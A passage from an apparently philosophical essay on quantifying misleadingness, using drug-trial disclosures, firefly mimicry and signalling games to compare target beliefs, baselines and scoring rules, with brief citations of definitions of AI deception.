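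An honest clerical error may deserve this leniency, but measuring against the speaker's credences also excuses speakers who don't deserve it, such as those who deceive themselves and then mislead others. Imagine that the company's chief scientist has seen all five results correctly filed, dismisses the failures for no good reason, and remains 90% confident in the drug. The company publishes only the two successes, and the doctor becomes 90% confident too. Her belief now matches the scientist's, so the measured gap is zero even though the company withheld the failures.

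The speaker's beliefs still matter to whether the company deceived anyone. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Berger, 2026) argues this point about AI systems and criticises definitions that consider only a statement's effects. On Berger's account, a strategic deceiver causes a false belief or prevents a true one, while itself believing the truth, and does this because it wants the other party to be wrong. Beliefs and desires here are any internal states that play the right role in guiding behaviour, so even a thermostat has very simple ones.

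The deluded scientist would not count as strategically deceptive under Berger's conditions, since he believes in the drug. The doctor's beliefs can still be 1.191 nats from the full-information posterior, because that gap measures how the message affected her. If we used the scientist's credences as the target instead, we would lose this information about the doctor and learn little about his motives.

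### What the receiver would endorse under better conditions

Tarsney also proposes a standard for AI-generated text, one that doesn't require deciding whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions. Tarsney calls a statement deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move its addressee's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", where she has been presented with all the available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to deliberate, given the question's difficulty. Tarsney suggests KL divergence as one way to measure the distance.

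Information counts as "available" if it is available to humanity as a whole, as records on the public internet are. The conditions are only semi-ideal because they leave out much of what philosophers usually include in ideal conditions. The addressee doesn't get information that nobody has made public, she may reason badly or draw the wrong conclusions from the records she sees, and her time is limited. Tarsney asks which beliefs she would endorse as appropriate for her actual situation, since a better-informed version of a person can have different reasons from the person herself. These will usually be the beliefs she would form under the better conditions.

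One advantage of this modest standard is that researchers could put real people in something close to semi-ideal conditions and find out what they believe. It also avoids a form of paternalism that Tarsney thinks we should not accept from AI systems. If the target were instead whatever the evidence supports, a system could hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects from someone who would overreact to it, and score well for leaving her with the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.

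This problem can also arise in the drug trials. Suppose a nervous doctor starts at even odds and gives failures twice the weight they deserve, so a failure divides her odds by 9 while a success multiplies them by 3. A full report takes her odds to 1 to 81, a credence of 0.012. A company that knows this could report just one success and one failure, which would bring her to 0.25, the credence that all five trials support.

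So far we have calculated the full-information posterior by correct updating. With that target, the partial report leaves no gap and the full report leaves a gap of 0.549 nats. Now suppose the doctor would still assign a probability of 0.012 after reading everything and thinking it over. With her considered view as the target, the full report leaves no gap and the partial report leaves a gap of 0.235 nats. Under Tarsney's approach, it is therefore better to tell her everything.

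The disadvantage is that if a reader reasons badly under semi-ideal conditions, the beliefs she would reach there are a bad target. If careful study would only entrench her false theory, a statement that led her to abandon it would count as deceptive. Tarsney accepts this risk because the alternative lets developers or regulators decide which beliefs are rational.

Semi-ideal conditions are also a better target when the evidence a speaker omits is public. In one of Tarsney's examples, a carmaker advertises a safety award and doesn't mention that a more credible organisation gave its award to a competitor. Both awards are on the public record, so the addressee would learn about both under semi-ideal conditions. The drug company's failures are only in its own files. If nobody has published them, the addressee wouldn't learn about them even under semi-ideal conditions. After reading about two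 successes, she might well endorse a credence of 0.9, and the announcement would look harmless. When a speaker has private evidence, the target has to include it.

### Whose prior goes into the target

The full-information posterior combines the evidence with a prior, and different people have different priors. Suppose a sceptical doctor updates correctly but starts with a credence of 0.1, while the company started at even odds. The five trials together divide anyone's odds by 3, so the sceptic's odds fall from 1:9 to 1:27, a credence of about 0.036, and the company's credence falls to 0.25. Here are the changes for the sceptic with each of these posteriors as the target.

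| What the company reports | Sceptic's credence that the drug works | KL change, company's 0.25 as target | KL change, her own 0.036 as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two positive trials | 0.5 | +0.038 | +0.509 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All five trials | 0.036 | +0.206 | −0.030 |

With the company's posterior as the target, a sceptic who has read all the evidence and updated correctly counts as misled. The cherry-picked announcement also appears to harm her less than full disclosure does, because it happens to push her towards the company's more optimistic opinion. Using her own full-information posterior as the target ranks the reports correctly. The +0.206 comes from a disagreement that existed before the company published anything, so the company's choice of message didn't cause it.

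Sobel disagrees and says that when the parties have different priors, we should apply his definitions from the sender's perspective. That makes sense for judging the sender's intent. A company that overlooks the sceptic's prior may sincerely expect full disclosure to bring her to 0.25. But Sobel also notes that with different priors, an intention to deceive may not match the effect on the receiver, and a measure of misleadingness is about that effect.

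The choice of prior is also connected to a dispute about rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the Uniqueness Thesis, the view that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences, with permissivism, the view that some bodies of evidence allow more than one. If permissivists are right, the sceptic and the company may both be reasonable, and neither has to be judged by the other's posterior.

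Even if the Uniqueness Thesis is right, different people may need different targets because they have different evidence. The sceptic may have started at 0.1 because she has seen similar drugs fail in her own patients. The one correct response to her evidence and the company's combined then need not be 0.25. Even if her prior is unreasonable, a measurer who corrects it in the target will attribute to the message an error that was already in her prior.

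Anyone who uses the receiver's prior also has to avoid counting evidence twice. A doctor who started at 0.5 and has read about the two successes is now at 0.9. Updating that belief on only the three failures she hasn't seen gives her full-information posterior, 0.25. Updating it on all five results would count the successes twice and give 0.75.

### Evidence the speaker could easily have obtained

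So far the target has included only evidence the speaker has seen, so a company can lower the standard by not looking. Suppose the drug company receives five sealed trial reports. An employee opens two at random, finds both positive, and announces them without opening the rest. Those two reports support a credence of 0.9, which is also the original doctor's credence after the announcement, so her gap is zero. But the other three reports are negative. Including them lowers the target to 0.25 and raises her gap to 1.191 nats.

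The company had no reason to expect such a bad result. Given the two reports it had read, the chance that the other three were all negative was about 6%. The gap left by not opening them, averaged over what they might have contained, was only 0.128 nats. But opening three envelopes takes a minute, and a doctor who hears from a drug company will assume it has read its own reports.

Adding evidence to the target has a predictable effect on average. Let *t* be the posterior based on the evidence the speaker holds, and *t*⁺ the posterior after some further evidence. If the receiver's belief *q* doesn't depend on that further evidence, then

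average KL(*t*⁺‖*q*) = KL(*t*‖*q*) + average KL(*t*⁺‖*t*)

where the averages cover everything the further evidence might show, weighted by how likely it is given what the speaker holds. The last term doesn't depend on the message. Before anyone opens the envelopes, including their contents in the target therefore raises the expected gap of every message by the same amount, and the ranking of messages stays the same. The ranking can change once someone reads them.

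The truth is the extreme case of this, in which the further evidence settles the question completely. In the original example, where the company had read all five reports, the last term then equals 0.562 nats, which no announcement could have removed.

Someone still has to decide how much evidence to include that the speaker hasn't read. Tarsney cites a proposal by Evans and colleagues to hold AI systems responsible for "negligent falsehoods", statements they "should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false". A similar rule for evidence would include whatever a careful speaker in the same position would have checked. Tarsney's own standard includes everything on the public record, whether or not the speaker looked. This leaves less to argue about over what counts as careful, but it could be harsh on a small clinic that missed an obscure report.

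Neither rule defines exactly how much searching is enough, so it helps to calculate the gap twice, once with the evidence the speaker had read and once with the evidence the speaker could easily have read. For the company with the sealed reports, the two gaps are 0 and 1.191 nats, so the doctor's entire gap comes from the three unopened envelopes.

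## Choosing the comparison: prior belief, silence or a better message

Once we have a target, we can measure how far the doctor's belief is from it. To say that a message misled her, we also need to decide what to compare that belief with.

Suppose a second company ran five trials of its own drug and only one succeeded. It publishes one of the failures and withholds the other four results. The doctor starts with a credence of 0.5 that the drug works, and she assumes that a company publishes either its whole record or, if the record is very bad, nothing. She takes the one failure for the whole record, and her credence falls to 0.25. If the company had published nothing, she would have suspected a worse record and her credence would have fallen further, say to 0.1. If she had seen all five results, her credence would have been 0.036.

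The published failure leaves a KL gap of 0.173 nats. Here is how that compares with the gaps she might have had instead.

| Comparison belief | Credence that the drug works | KL gap | Difference made by publishing one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her prior | 0.5 | 0.539 | −0.366 |
| Her belief after silence | 0.1 | 0.030 | +0.143 |
| Her belief after all five results | 0.036 | 0 | +0.173 |

The company left her with beliefs that were much better than her prior but worse than those that silence or full publication would have produced. All three comparisons go in the same direction under the Brier score.

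### The prior

Fallis and Lewis compare the receiver's posterior with the prior. This is the easiest comparison to make because it requires knowing only what the receiver believed before and after the message, not what the speaker might have said instead.

Comparing with the prior belief also separates misleading from withholding. The second company left the doctor better informed than she had been, though much less informed than she could have been. Fallis and Lewis accept that this can be sneaky, but they don't think all sneaky behaviour is deceptive.

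Sobel has two objections to using the prior. One is that a message can count as deceptive even if the receiver's beliefs don't depend on what the message is. For example, a doctor might become 90% confident in any drug whose maker sends her a press release, whatever the release contains. If the first company, with its two successes and three failures, sends her all five results, the change is still +1.060 nats. Nothing the company could have written would have changed her belief, so Sobel would not hold it responsible for her error.

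Sobel also objects that a speaker may have no way to avoid deceiving. He thinks any notion of deception must leave the speaker a way to avoid it. In the earlier example, the company ran only two trials, both successful, but the suspicious doctor wrongly believes that it ran five and publishes only its successes. Her credence falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if the company reports both successes, to 0.036 if it reports one, and to 0.004 if it reports none. The evidence supports 0.9, so every option moves her further from the target.

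Both problems arise only when the receiver misunderstands the speaker. If a Bayesian doctor knows the company's reporting policy, her posteriors average to her prior. So if every message leads her to the same belief, that belief is her prior, and the change is zero. If the target is the truth, at least one message must also leave her credence in the true state no lower than before, though the company may not be free to send it. But real readers often misunderstand companies, so this doesn't answer the objections.

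How much they matter depends on what we are measuring. The press release did make the first doctor's beliefs worse, and a hospital worried about her prescriptions should want to know that. But a regulator who fined the company for that effect would be punishing the company for the doctor's habits.

### Silence

We could instead ask what the doctor would have believed if the company had said nothing. Several of the earlier calculations assumed that silence would leave her prior unchanged, which makes the two comparisons the same. Sobel points out that they generally differ, because receivers can draw conclusions from silence.

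Suppose the doctor knows that a company publishes all five of its results if at least three are successes, and otherwise publishes nothing. Silence then means there were at most two successes. This happens 10.4% of the time if the drug works and 89.6% of the time if it doesn't, so a doctor who starts at even odds and hears nothing lowers her belief that the drug works to 0.104. For the first company, whose results support a belief of 0.25, publishing nothing would have informed her by reducing the gap from 0.131 nats at her prior to 0.087 nats.

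Silence can also mislead, even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a company has five successes but can't publish them yet because a journal is still reviewing its paper. The doctor hears nothing and lowers her belief to 0.104, while the evidence supports 0.996. This increases the divergence by 1.566 nats, more than the cherry-picked announcement did.

Anyone who uses silence as the comparison therefore has to find out what the receiver expected. Someone who has never heard of the company won't notice its silence and will keep their prior. A specialist who has been waiting for the results may draw a strong conclusion from it. A vague press release could then look harmless for one reader and misleading for the other, even if both end up with the same belief.

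Silence is the right comparison when the speaker's realistic alternative was to say nothing. A regulator deciding whether to ban an advertisement should ask what consumers would believe without it. But we can't use this comparison to judge whether silence itself was misleading, because comparing silence with silence always gives zero. A company that hides a dangerous side effect by publishing nothing would be scored as not misleading.

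### The best message the speaker could have sent

Sobel compares the receiver's beliefs with those that another feasible message would have produced. The shortfall quantifies this comparison, although Sobel's ordering of beliefs is stricter than a comparison of gaps.

This deals with both of his objections to the prior. If a receiver responds to every message in the same way, every message leaves the same gap and the shortfall is zero. If the speaker has a finite set of messages, at least one must leave the smallest gap, so the speaker can always avoid a shortfall. Reporting both successes to the suspicious doctor still makes her belief worse, but the company has no shortfall because no other message it could have sent would have left a smaller gap.

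The drawback is that a message can greatly improve the receiver's beliefs and still count as deceptive. Sobel considers disclosure games, in which a sender can withhold information but can't make false claims. In these games, revealing part of the truth is deceptive whenever the sender could have revealed all of it.

Partial disclosure can even be the only equilibrium (an outcome in which neither side gains by changing its own behaviour), for example when the receiver isn't sure that the sender knows anything. Suppose half of all companies know whether their drug works and half don't. Companies that know their drug works say so, and the rest stay silent. A doctor who starts at even odds and hears nothing then gives the drug a 1/3 probability of working. If the company knows that its drug is useless, its silence has raised her credence in the truth from 1/2 to 2/3, which changes her belief's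 divergence from the truth by −0.288 nats. But she would have been certain if the company had told her, so the shortfall is 0.405 nats. The company therefore informed her if the comparison is with her prior, but deceived her on Sobel's definition.

Sobel accepts this result and suggests that it fits the way regulators think. The Federal Trade Commission's policy says that omitting information may be deceptive. The result fits less well with the view that withholding information only keeps people ignorant. In one of Sobel's examples, a doctor conceals the details of a terminal diagnosis to spare a patient pain. Sobel counts this as deception that benefits the patient, and many people would agree. But a true and helpful answer could almost always have included more, and few people would say that every such answer deceives.

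It is therefore better to report the size of the shortfall than to call every message with a positive shortfall misleading. Whoever measures it also has to decide which messages were available. Sobel discusses a job market in which the most able worker could prove her ability with an expensive credential but prefers not to pay for it. Employers can't distinguish her from other applicants, and under his definition she has deceived them about how good she is. If we left out messages that cost too much to send, she would have no shortfall. That seems fairer to her, but someone would have to set the cost limit.

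### A firefly that copies a mating signal

Male *Photinus* fireflies look for females by their flashes. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, copy those flashes, lure the males in and eat them. Skyrms thought this was plainly deception, but none of the three comparisons easily gives that answer.

In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, the blogger Zack Davis works through a version with invented species and numbers. Before a male sees anything, the probability is 1/3 that the area ahead contains a mate, 1/6 a predator and 1/2 nothing. At first, only mates flash, so a male who sees a flash becomes certain that he has found one. Then a mutant predator starts to copy the signal. A male who sees its flash lowers his credence in a predator from 1/6 to zero, so the flash misleads him badly. His Brier score rises from 1.06 to 2, the worst possible.

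Over many generations, males adapt. At the new equilibrium, both mates and predators flash, and males respond as if they know this. A flash now rules out an empty area but leaves the ratio of mates to predators at two to one. The male's credence in a mate rises from 1/3 to 2/3, and his credence in a predator from 1/6 to 1/3.

If a predator is there, the male's credence in the truth has doubled. His log score improves from 1.79 to 1.10 and his Brier score from 1.06 to 0.89. In their 2019 paper, Fallis and Lewis accept the consequence that the copied signal misled males when the mimicry began but neither misleads nor deceives them at equilibrium.

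Comparing the flash with silence makes the predator look even better. At equilibrium, all mates and predators flash, so a dark area must be empty. If a predator stayed dark, a passing male would be certain that nothing was there, and his credence in the truth would be zero.

Whether a better message was available depends on how males would respond to other flashes. Fallis and Lewis argue that a completely new signal wouldn't change a receiver's probabilities, since signals have no meaning outside an established strategy. If so, an unfamiliar flash would leave the male's credence in a predator at 1/6. The copied signal, which raises it to 1/3, is then the best one available, and its shortfall is zero. But if predators also had their own flash that males recognised, using it would have made the male certain of the danger, and the copied signal would have a shortfall of 1.10 nats.

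Davis objects to the argument that the predator's flash isn't misleading because males have adapted to it. He compares this argument to a business executive's question about whether a lie is still a lie if everyone knows it is one. We call the flash a mating signal, rather than a signal that means "two-thirds mate, one-third predator", because predators depend on a meaning that mates established. Davis doesn't mind whether we call the result deception, but he wants to track whether a signal persists because it makes receivers' beliefs less accurate. Comparing the male's beliefs before and after the flash doesn't show this.

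Fallis and Lewis later changed their verdict in *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021). They start from the same puzzle, that the male correctly learns that he is dealing with either a mate or a mimic. But they offer a new account of what a signal means, under which mimicry does mislead and deceive him.

Other philosophers have tried to explain how the flash could be false. Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, where different states produce different signals. At that equilibrium only mates would flash, so a flash means "mate" and a predator's flash is false. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, say that a trait is deceptive if its function is to give the receiver the same representation as the thing it copies would, but with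 false content. They reject the reading "mate or predator" because it would make the signal true whoever sent it.

One advantage of these accounts is that they can distinguish the fireflies from monarch and viceroy butterflies, which look alike and both taste unpleasant. A bird that sees one of these butterflies can't tell which it is, just as the male firefly can't tell a mate from a predator. Artiga and Paternotte say the butterflies only hide part of the truth, because their appearance doesn't have the function of making the bird represent anything falsely.

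In effect, Birch compares the actual signal with its counterpart in an honest population. We could apply a similar comparison to credences by scoring a male who takes every flash to mean "mate". When he saw a flash, his credence that a predator sent it would fall to zero, and the flash would count as badly misleading. But the males at equilibrium are not this credulous. A signal can be false by Birch's standard and still make the actual receiver's credences more accurate.

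We can also compare whole populations. Before the mimicry began, the presence or absence of a flash gave males an average of 0.637 nats of information about what was in the area. At the new equilibrium, it gives them 0.693 nats. They can no longer be sure that a flash comes from a mate, but they can now be sure that a dark area contains no predator. By this measure, which treats the three possibilities alike, mimicry made males slightly better informed.

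A single signal can still mislead a receiver who understands the system, as the endorsement of a useless drug misled the doctor earlier. In Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao's *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (2018), males signal their quality to females, and at one equilibrium some low-quality males send the costly high-quality signal. Fallis and Lewis note that this signal moves a female's probabilities from 1/4 for high quality and 3/4 for low quality to 1/2 for each. If the male is low quality, her credence in the truth has fallen, and the change in divergence is +0.405 nats. The firefly case differs because the flash rules out an empty area without favouring mates over predators.

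### When messages have to be short

So far, the best available message has usually been the one that reveals everything, but a channel often can't carry that much information. The philosopher Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, treats a sender and receiver as jointly managing a communication channel that connects states of the world to the receiver's acts. He borrows the rate-distortion function from information theory, which gives the minimum information a channel must carry to keep errors below a chosen level. If there are three equally likely states, each with a different correct act, the receiver needs 1.58 bits to get everything right and will guess wrong two-thirds of the time with no information.

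When the sender and receiver want different things, they count different outcomes as errors. Martínez uses an abstract game from Skyrms. Fallis and Lewis illustrate it with a species that has three equally common types of female. The females signal to males, who then choose where to mate. In each cell, the first number is the female's payoff and the second is the male's.

| Female's type | On land | In the water | On the beach |
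|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females both want to go to the beach, while males would rather know which type they have met. If those two types send the same signal, males take them to the beach. Females then get an average of 10 and males get 8.7. If males always knew the type and acted on it, males would get 10 and females 4.7.

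As a fair compromise, Martínez considers the point halfway between these outcomes, where females average 7.3 and males 9.3. One way to reach it is with three signals, which send males to the land, the water and the beach. Terrestrial females send the beach signal 70% of the time and the land signal otherwise. Amphibious females send the beach signal 30% of the time and the water signal otherwise. Aquatic females always send the water signal.

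When a male receives the beach signal, he assigns a probability of 0.7 to terrestrial and 0.3 to amphibious. If the female is amphibious, his credence in the truth has fallen from 1/3 to 0.3, so the signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition. It is also misleading by Fallis and Lewis's test, because his inaccuracy rises by 0.105 on the log score and 0.313 on the Brier score. Yet a fully cooperative team trying to serve both sides equally might have designed this system. Martínez concludes that we can't tell from one signal whether anyone is manipulating anyone, because a signal only makes sense as part of its channel.

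I would expect most people to find that persuasive about manipulation, but it doesn't show that the male's beliefs are fine.

 

Martínez's construction gives a reason to keep the two questions apart. Any channel that signals can produce can also be produced with fully revealing signals, as long as the receiver chooses acts with the right probabilities. Females could always reveal their type, and males could agree to go to the beach with 70% of terrestrial females and 30% of amphibious ones. The payoffs would be identical but nobody would be misled, so only a measure of beliefs can distinguish the two arrangements. Neither would be stable among self-interested animals, since Martínez notes that no equilibrium reaches any of his fair compromises.

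Davis replies to Martínez in *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* (2021). He imagines a health agency that advises the public against wearing masks during a pandemic to save a limited supply for doctors. If we look only at the channel between the state of the world and people's actions, the agency may simply be choosing the signal with the best results. Davis accepts that people with different interests will communicate strategically, but he wants to distinguish messages designed to reflect the facts that matter to a decision from those designed to control someone else's decision.

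Martínez limits the rate of information rather than the length of a message, and he doesn't discuss summaries. But a summary also has limited capacity, so the fair comparison is the best message of the same length. Following Davis, "best" should mean the message that leaves the smallest gap in the reader's beliefs, regardless of what the author wants the reader to do.

Suppose a regulator requires every drug to carry a green label if most of its trials succeeded and a red label if most failed. One drug has succeeded in four trials and failed in five, so the full evidence supports a credence of 0.25. A doctor who starts at even odds, knows the rule and knows that there were nine trials moves to 0.049 when she sees the red label. This increases the gap between her credence and the one the full evidence supports from 0.131 nats to 0.230, so the label makes her beliefs worse. But a green label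 would have left a gap of 1.713 nats, so red was the best available label of that length and its shortfall is zero.

On average, the labelling system gives her 0.498 of the 0.693 nats she would need to be certain whether a drug works, and no other cut-off between red and green would give her more. A cut-off that avoided misleading her about this drug would make the labels less informative overall. In this sense, Martínez's point that a good system with limited capacity can include misleading messages also applies to summaries.

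A length limit doesn't justify every omission, though. The first drug company's announcement, "Two trials found the drug effective", is six words long. The five-word message "Two of five trials succeeded" would have left no gap, so the announcement's shortfall is still the full 1.191 nats when we compare it only with messages of six words or fewer.

The right comparison also depends on who set the limit on the message. If a journalist has to fit a headline into eight words, it should be compared with other eight-word headlines. A company that designs its own two-colour label set that limit itself, so the comparison should include the more detailed labels it could have used.

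## Choosing which propositions to score

So far we have considered only one of the doctor's beliefs, about whether the drug works. When an announcement makes some of her beliefs more accurate and others less accurate, whether it counts as misleading can depend on which beliefs we score.

### A partition, a list or everything

Suppose the doctor wants to know whether the drug works and whether it is safe. There are four possibilities: it works and is safe, it works but is unsafe, it doesn't work but is safe, or it doesn't work and is unsafe. Exactly one of these is true, so they form a partition, and we can score her credences in them just as we scored her credences in "works" and "doesn't work".

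We could instead score a list of propositions we care about, such as "the drug works" and "the drug is safe". Both can be true, so her credences in them don't have to add up to 1. Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, scores each proposition separately and adds up the results. The Brier penalty for a single proposition is (credence − truth value)². The log penalty is −ln(credence) if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − credence) if it is false.

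A third option is to score every proposition that we can build from the four possibilities. Each proposition corresponds to a set of possibilities and is true if one of them holds. "The drug works" corresponds to two possibilities, for example, and "the drug is useless or unsafe" to three. With *n* possibilities there are 2ⁿ propositions, so here there are 16. These include the proposition that corresponds to all the possibilities, which must be true, and the one that corresponds to none, which must be false.

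Scoring everything sounds like the most neutral option, since it leaves nothing to choose. But if the doctor's credences obey the laws of probability, it gives the same verdicts as scoring the partition, at least with the Brier score:

Brier score over every proposition = 2ⁿ⁻² × Brier score over the partition

To prove this, let *e*ᵢ be the doctor's credence in hypothesis *i* minus its truth value. Her credences and the truth values each add up to 1, so these errors add up to zero. Her error about any proposition is the sum of her errors about the hypotheses under which it is true.

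Now square that sum and add up the squares over all 2ⁿ propositions. Each *e*ᵢ² appears once for every proposition that picks out hypothesis *i*, which is half of them, or 2ⁿ⁻¹. Each product *e*ᵢ*e*ⱼ of two different errors appears once for every proposition that picks out both hypotheses, which is a quarter of them, or 2ⁿ⁻². So

total = 2ⁿ⁻¹ Σ *e*ᵢ² + 2ⁿ⁻² Σ *e*ᵢ*e*ⱼ

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different hypotheses. Because the errors add up to zero, (Σ *e*ᵢ)² is also zero, which means that the second sum equals −Σ *e*ᵢ². The total is therefore (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2ⁿ⁻²) Σ *e*ᵢ², or 2ⁿ⁻² Σ *e*ᵢ².

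The same proof works for gaps, because the credences in a target belief also add up to 1. Weighting all propositions equally therefore multiplies every gap, change and shortfall by the same number, so it can't make an improvement count as a deterioration or change which of two messages is worse. In *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) calculate both kinds of score for an example with four hypotheses. The total over all 16 propositions is 6.688, four times the partition score of 1.672.

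The log score has no such identity. Suppose a patient has one of three infections, and a doctor gives a credence of 0.2 to the true one and 0.6 and 0.2 to the others. A test then correctly rules out the last infection, and her credences become 0.25, 0.75 and 0. These numbers come from one of Dunn's examples. Her log score over the partition improves from 1.61 to 1.39, because her credence in the truth has risen. But the sum of her log penalties for all eight propositions worsens from 5.50 to 5.55. The partition log score depends only on her credence in the true hypothesis, while the summed score also penalises her for becoming more confident in a particular false one. Anyone who reports a log score therefore has to say which kind it is.

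### One belief corrected and two damaged

Dunn gives an example with three abstract propositions in which the choice matters much more. We can make them about a drug. Let A be "the drug works", B "it is safe for the kidneys" and C "it is safe for the liver". All three are true. The doctor suspects that the drug is harmless and useless, but thinks that if it does work, it is probably strong enough to damage both organs. She then learns, correctly, that it works.

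| Hypothesis | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Works and harms neither organ (true) | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| Works and harms only the kidneys | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| Works and harms only the liver | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| Works and harms both | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Doesn't work and harms neither | 0.8 | 0 |

She has updated by conditionalization, so the ratios between her credences in the remaining hypotheses are the same as before. Her credence that the drug works has risen from 0.2 to 1. Her credence that it is safe for the kidneys and her credence that it is safe for the liver have each fallen from 0.806 to about 0.03.

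The message improves her partition log score, because her credence in the one completely true hypothesis is five times what it was. Dunn thinks it is wrong to conclude that the message helped her, and it is hard to disagree. She was right about two of the three propositions and badly wrong about the other, and now she is right about one and badly wrong about two. If we score A, B and C instead, her log and Brier scores both get much worse.

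She is also worse off by the partition Brier score, but only by luck. Dunn shows this by keeping all the credences the same and changing the facts. Suppose the drug works and is safe for the liver, but does harm the kidneys. Learning that the drug works then moves two of the doctor's beliefs closer to the truth and only one further away. Here are her scores before and after the message in both versions.

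| What is true | Log, partition | Brier, partition | Log, A, B and C | Brier, A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug harms neither organ | 5.70 → 4.09 | 1.67 → 1.87 | 2.04 → 6.80 | 0.71 → 1.87 |
| The drug harms only the kidneys | 5.70 → 4.09 | 1.67 → 1.87 | 3.47 → 3.44 | 1.33 → 0.94 |

The partition scores are the same in both rows because the doctor gives the true hypothesis the same credence in each. A partition score doesn't depend on how close each false hypothesis is to the truth, so it makes no difference that "works and harms both" is wrong about both organs in the first row but only one in the second.

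The scores for A, B and C do distinguish the two cases. In the second case, the log score improves by only 0.03, because the doctor's near-certainty that the drug harms the liver almost cancels the gains. Adding gains and losses assumes that a gain on one proposition can make up for a loss on another, and a measurer may not always want to accept that.

### Weighting the propositions

Dunn concludes that we should score propositions and give more weight to some than to others:

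weighted score = Σ λ(*X*) · s(*X*)

Here s(*X*) is the penalty for the credence in proposition *X* under whichever strictly proper rule we choose, and λ(*X*) is the weight we give to *X*. In the drug example, putting most of the weight on A, B, C and their negations produces the verdicts Dunn wants.

The weights can also reverse a verdict. In another of Dunn's examples, it will be both rainy and windy this evening. A forecaster gives that outcome a credence of 0.1, and gives 0.3 each to rain alone, wind alone and neither. She then rules out "neither", which raises her credence to 0.143 for both and to 0.429 each for rain alone and wind alone. Here are her Brier scores for different choices of propositions.

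| What we score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "It will rain" and "it will be windy" | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| "There will be both or neither" | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| All 16 propositions equally | 4.32 | 4.41 |

Her credence in rain has risen from 0.4 to 0.57, and so has her credence in wind, so her forecast is more accurate for someone who wants to know about either. But she has also become much more confident in the false proposition that there will be only one of the two. If her audience cares about that proposition, the new forecast is worse. Scoring all propositions equally makes the new forecast slightly worse, but by the identity above this score is the partition score multiplied by four, so it gives no independent reason to side with either audience.

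A weight of zero causes a different problem. Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.5 that a drug works and 0.5 that it is safe, and considers the two questions unrelated. A message then persuades her that the drug either works or is safe, but not both. Her credence in each proposition is still 0.5, so a score based only on those two propositions doesn't change. But if the drug both works and is safe, her credence in that combination has dropped from 0.25 to zero.

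Giving some propositions zero weight can also fail to penalize contradictory beliefs. Someone certain both that it will rain and that it won't gets a perfect score on a rainy day if we score only "it will rain". Dunn therefore recommends giving every proposition at least a very small weight. He cites a proof by Pérez Carballo that a weighted sum of strictly proper scores is strictly proper when every weight is positive.

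### Who sets the weights

Dunn lets the weights depend on the interests of either the person whose beliefs we are scoring or whoever is doing the scoring. He also mentions that some propositions might be objectively more important to inquiry, perhaps because they explain more, but he doesn't assume this.

Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, describes a stricter view on which only credences and truth values should affect the score, which rules out giving extra weight to propositions that are informative or practically important. Defenders of this view say that an informative proposition may take more evidence to justify, but that this doesn't make a belief in it any more or less accurate. Opponents reply that being confident in a specific truth is a greater achievement than being equally confident in a vague one, and Joyce leaves readers to decide between the two positions.

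We can measure how misleading a message is without settling that dispute. The strict view may be right about what makes a belief accurate, but we must still decide which beliefs to examine. For example, a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know whether it damages the liver, but may not care whether the founder of the company that makes it studied chemistry.

The question the receiver asked is often the best guide to which propositions to score, because a measurer can usually establish what it was. *Accuracy and Verisimilitude* (Schoenfield, 2022) shows how much the question can matter. A party host deciding how many chairs to put out cares about propositions like "at most fifteen people will come". A host planning a game for pairs cares more about "an even number of people will come". If fifteen guests will come, a prediction of fourteen is better than one of thirteen for the chairs but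 worse for the game.

Receivers don't always ask the question they need answered, though. A patient may ask only whether a drug works because it hasn't occurred to her that it could be dangerous. If we scored only her question, a reply that falsely reassured her about the danger would look harmless. So it makes sense to also score any proposition that would affect her decision. Choosing propositions by their explanatory importance may suit a scientist who wants to understand how a drug works, but it seems less useful for identifying what a patient needs to know before taking it.

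A speaker who can influence the weights can influence whether the message counts as misleading. In Dunn's drug example, the message is misleading by the Brier score when A, B and C have equal weights, but it would count as helpful if A had more than 2.8 times the weight of each of the others. The company could get this result without openly asking for it, by proposing a list that contained "the drug works", "the drug does better than a placebo" and "patients benefit from the drug", along with one proposition about each organ. The doctor has almost the same credence in the first three, so an unweighted total would count her one improved belief three times. Her score would fall from 1.99 to 1.87, an apparent improvement.

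A hostile critic could do the same with a long list of side effects. The best protection is for someone other than the speaker or the critic to fix the propositions and weights before seeing how the receiver's beliefs changed. Publishing a separate score for each proposition also helps, because readers with other priorities can then apply their own weights.

### Closeness to the truth

The partition scores failed in Dunn's drug example because some false hypotheses were closer to the truth than others. Philosophers call this closeness verisimilitude or truthlikeness. In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie discusses the well-known example of Copernicus, who was as confident that the earth's orbit is circular as Kepler was that it is an ellipse. The pull of the moon and other planets disturbs the orbit, so both were wrong, but Kepler was closer to the truth.

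Joyce once suggested that we don't need a special measure for this, because someone who believes in Kepler's ellipse will also believe many more truths. Oddie shows that counting all truths equally doesn't work. If you are certain of one false hypothesis, you are wrong about a proposition exactly when it is true under your hypothesis and false under the true one, or the reverse. Each case covers a quarter of all propositions, so you are wrong about half of them, whichever false hypothesis you believe. Kepler scores better only if some propositions count for more than others.

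Oddie argues that weights can't fully solve the problem. He proposes a principle called Proximity, which requires that if you divide your credence among several hypotheses and then move all of it to the one closest to the truth, you never become less accurate. He proves that no proper score of the usual kind satisfies this principle.

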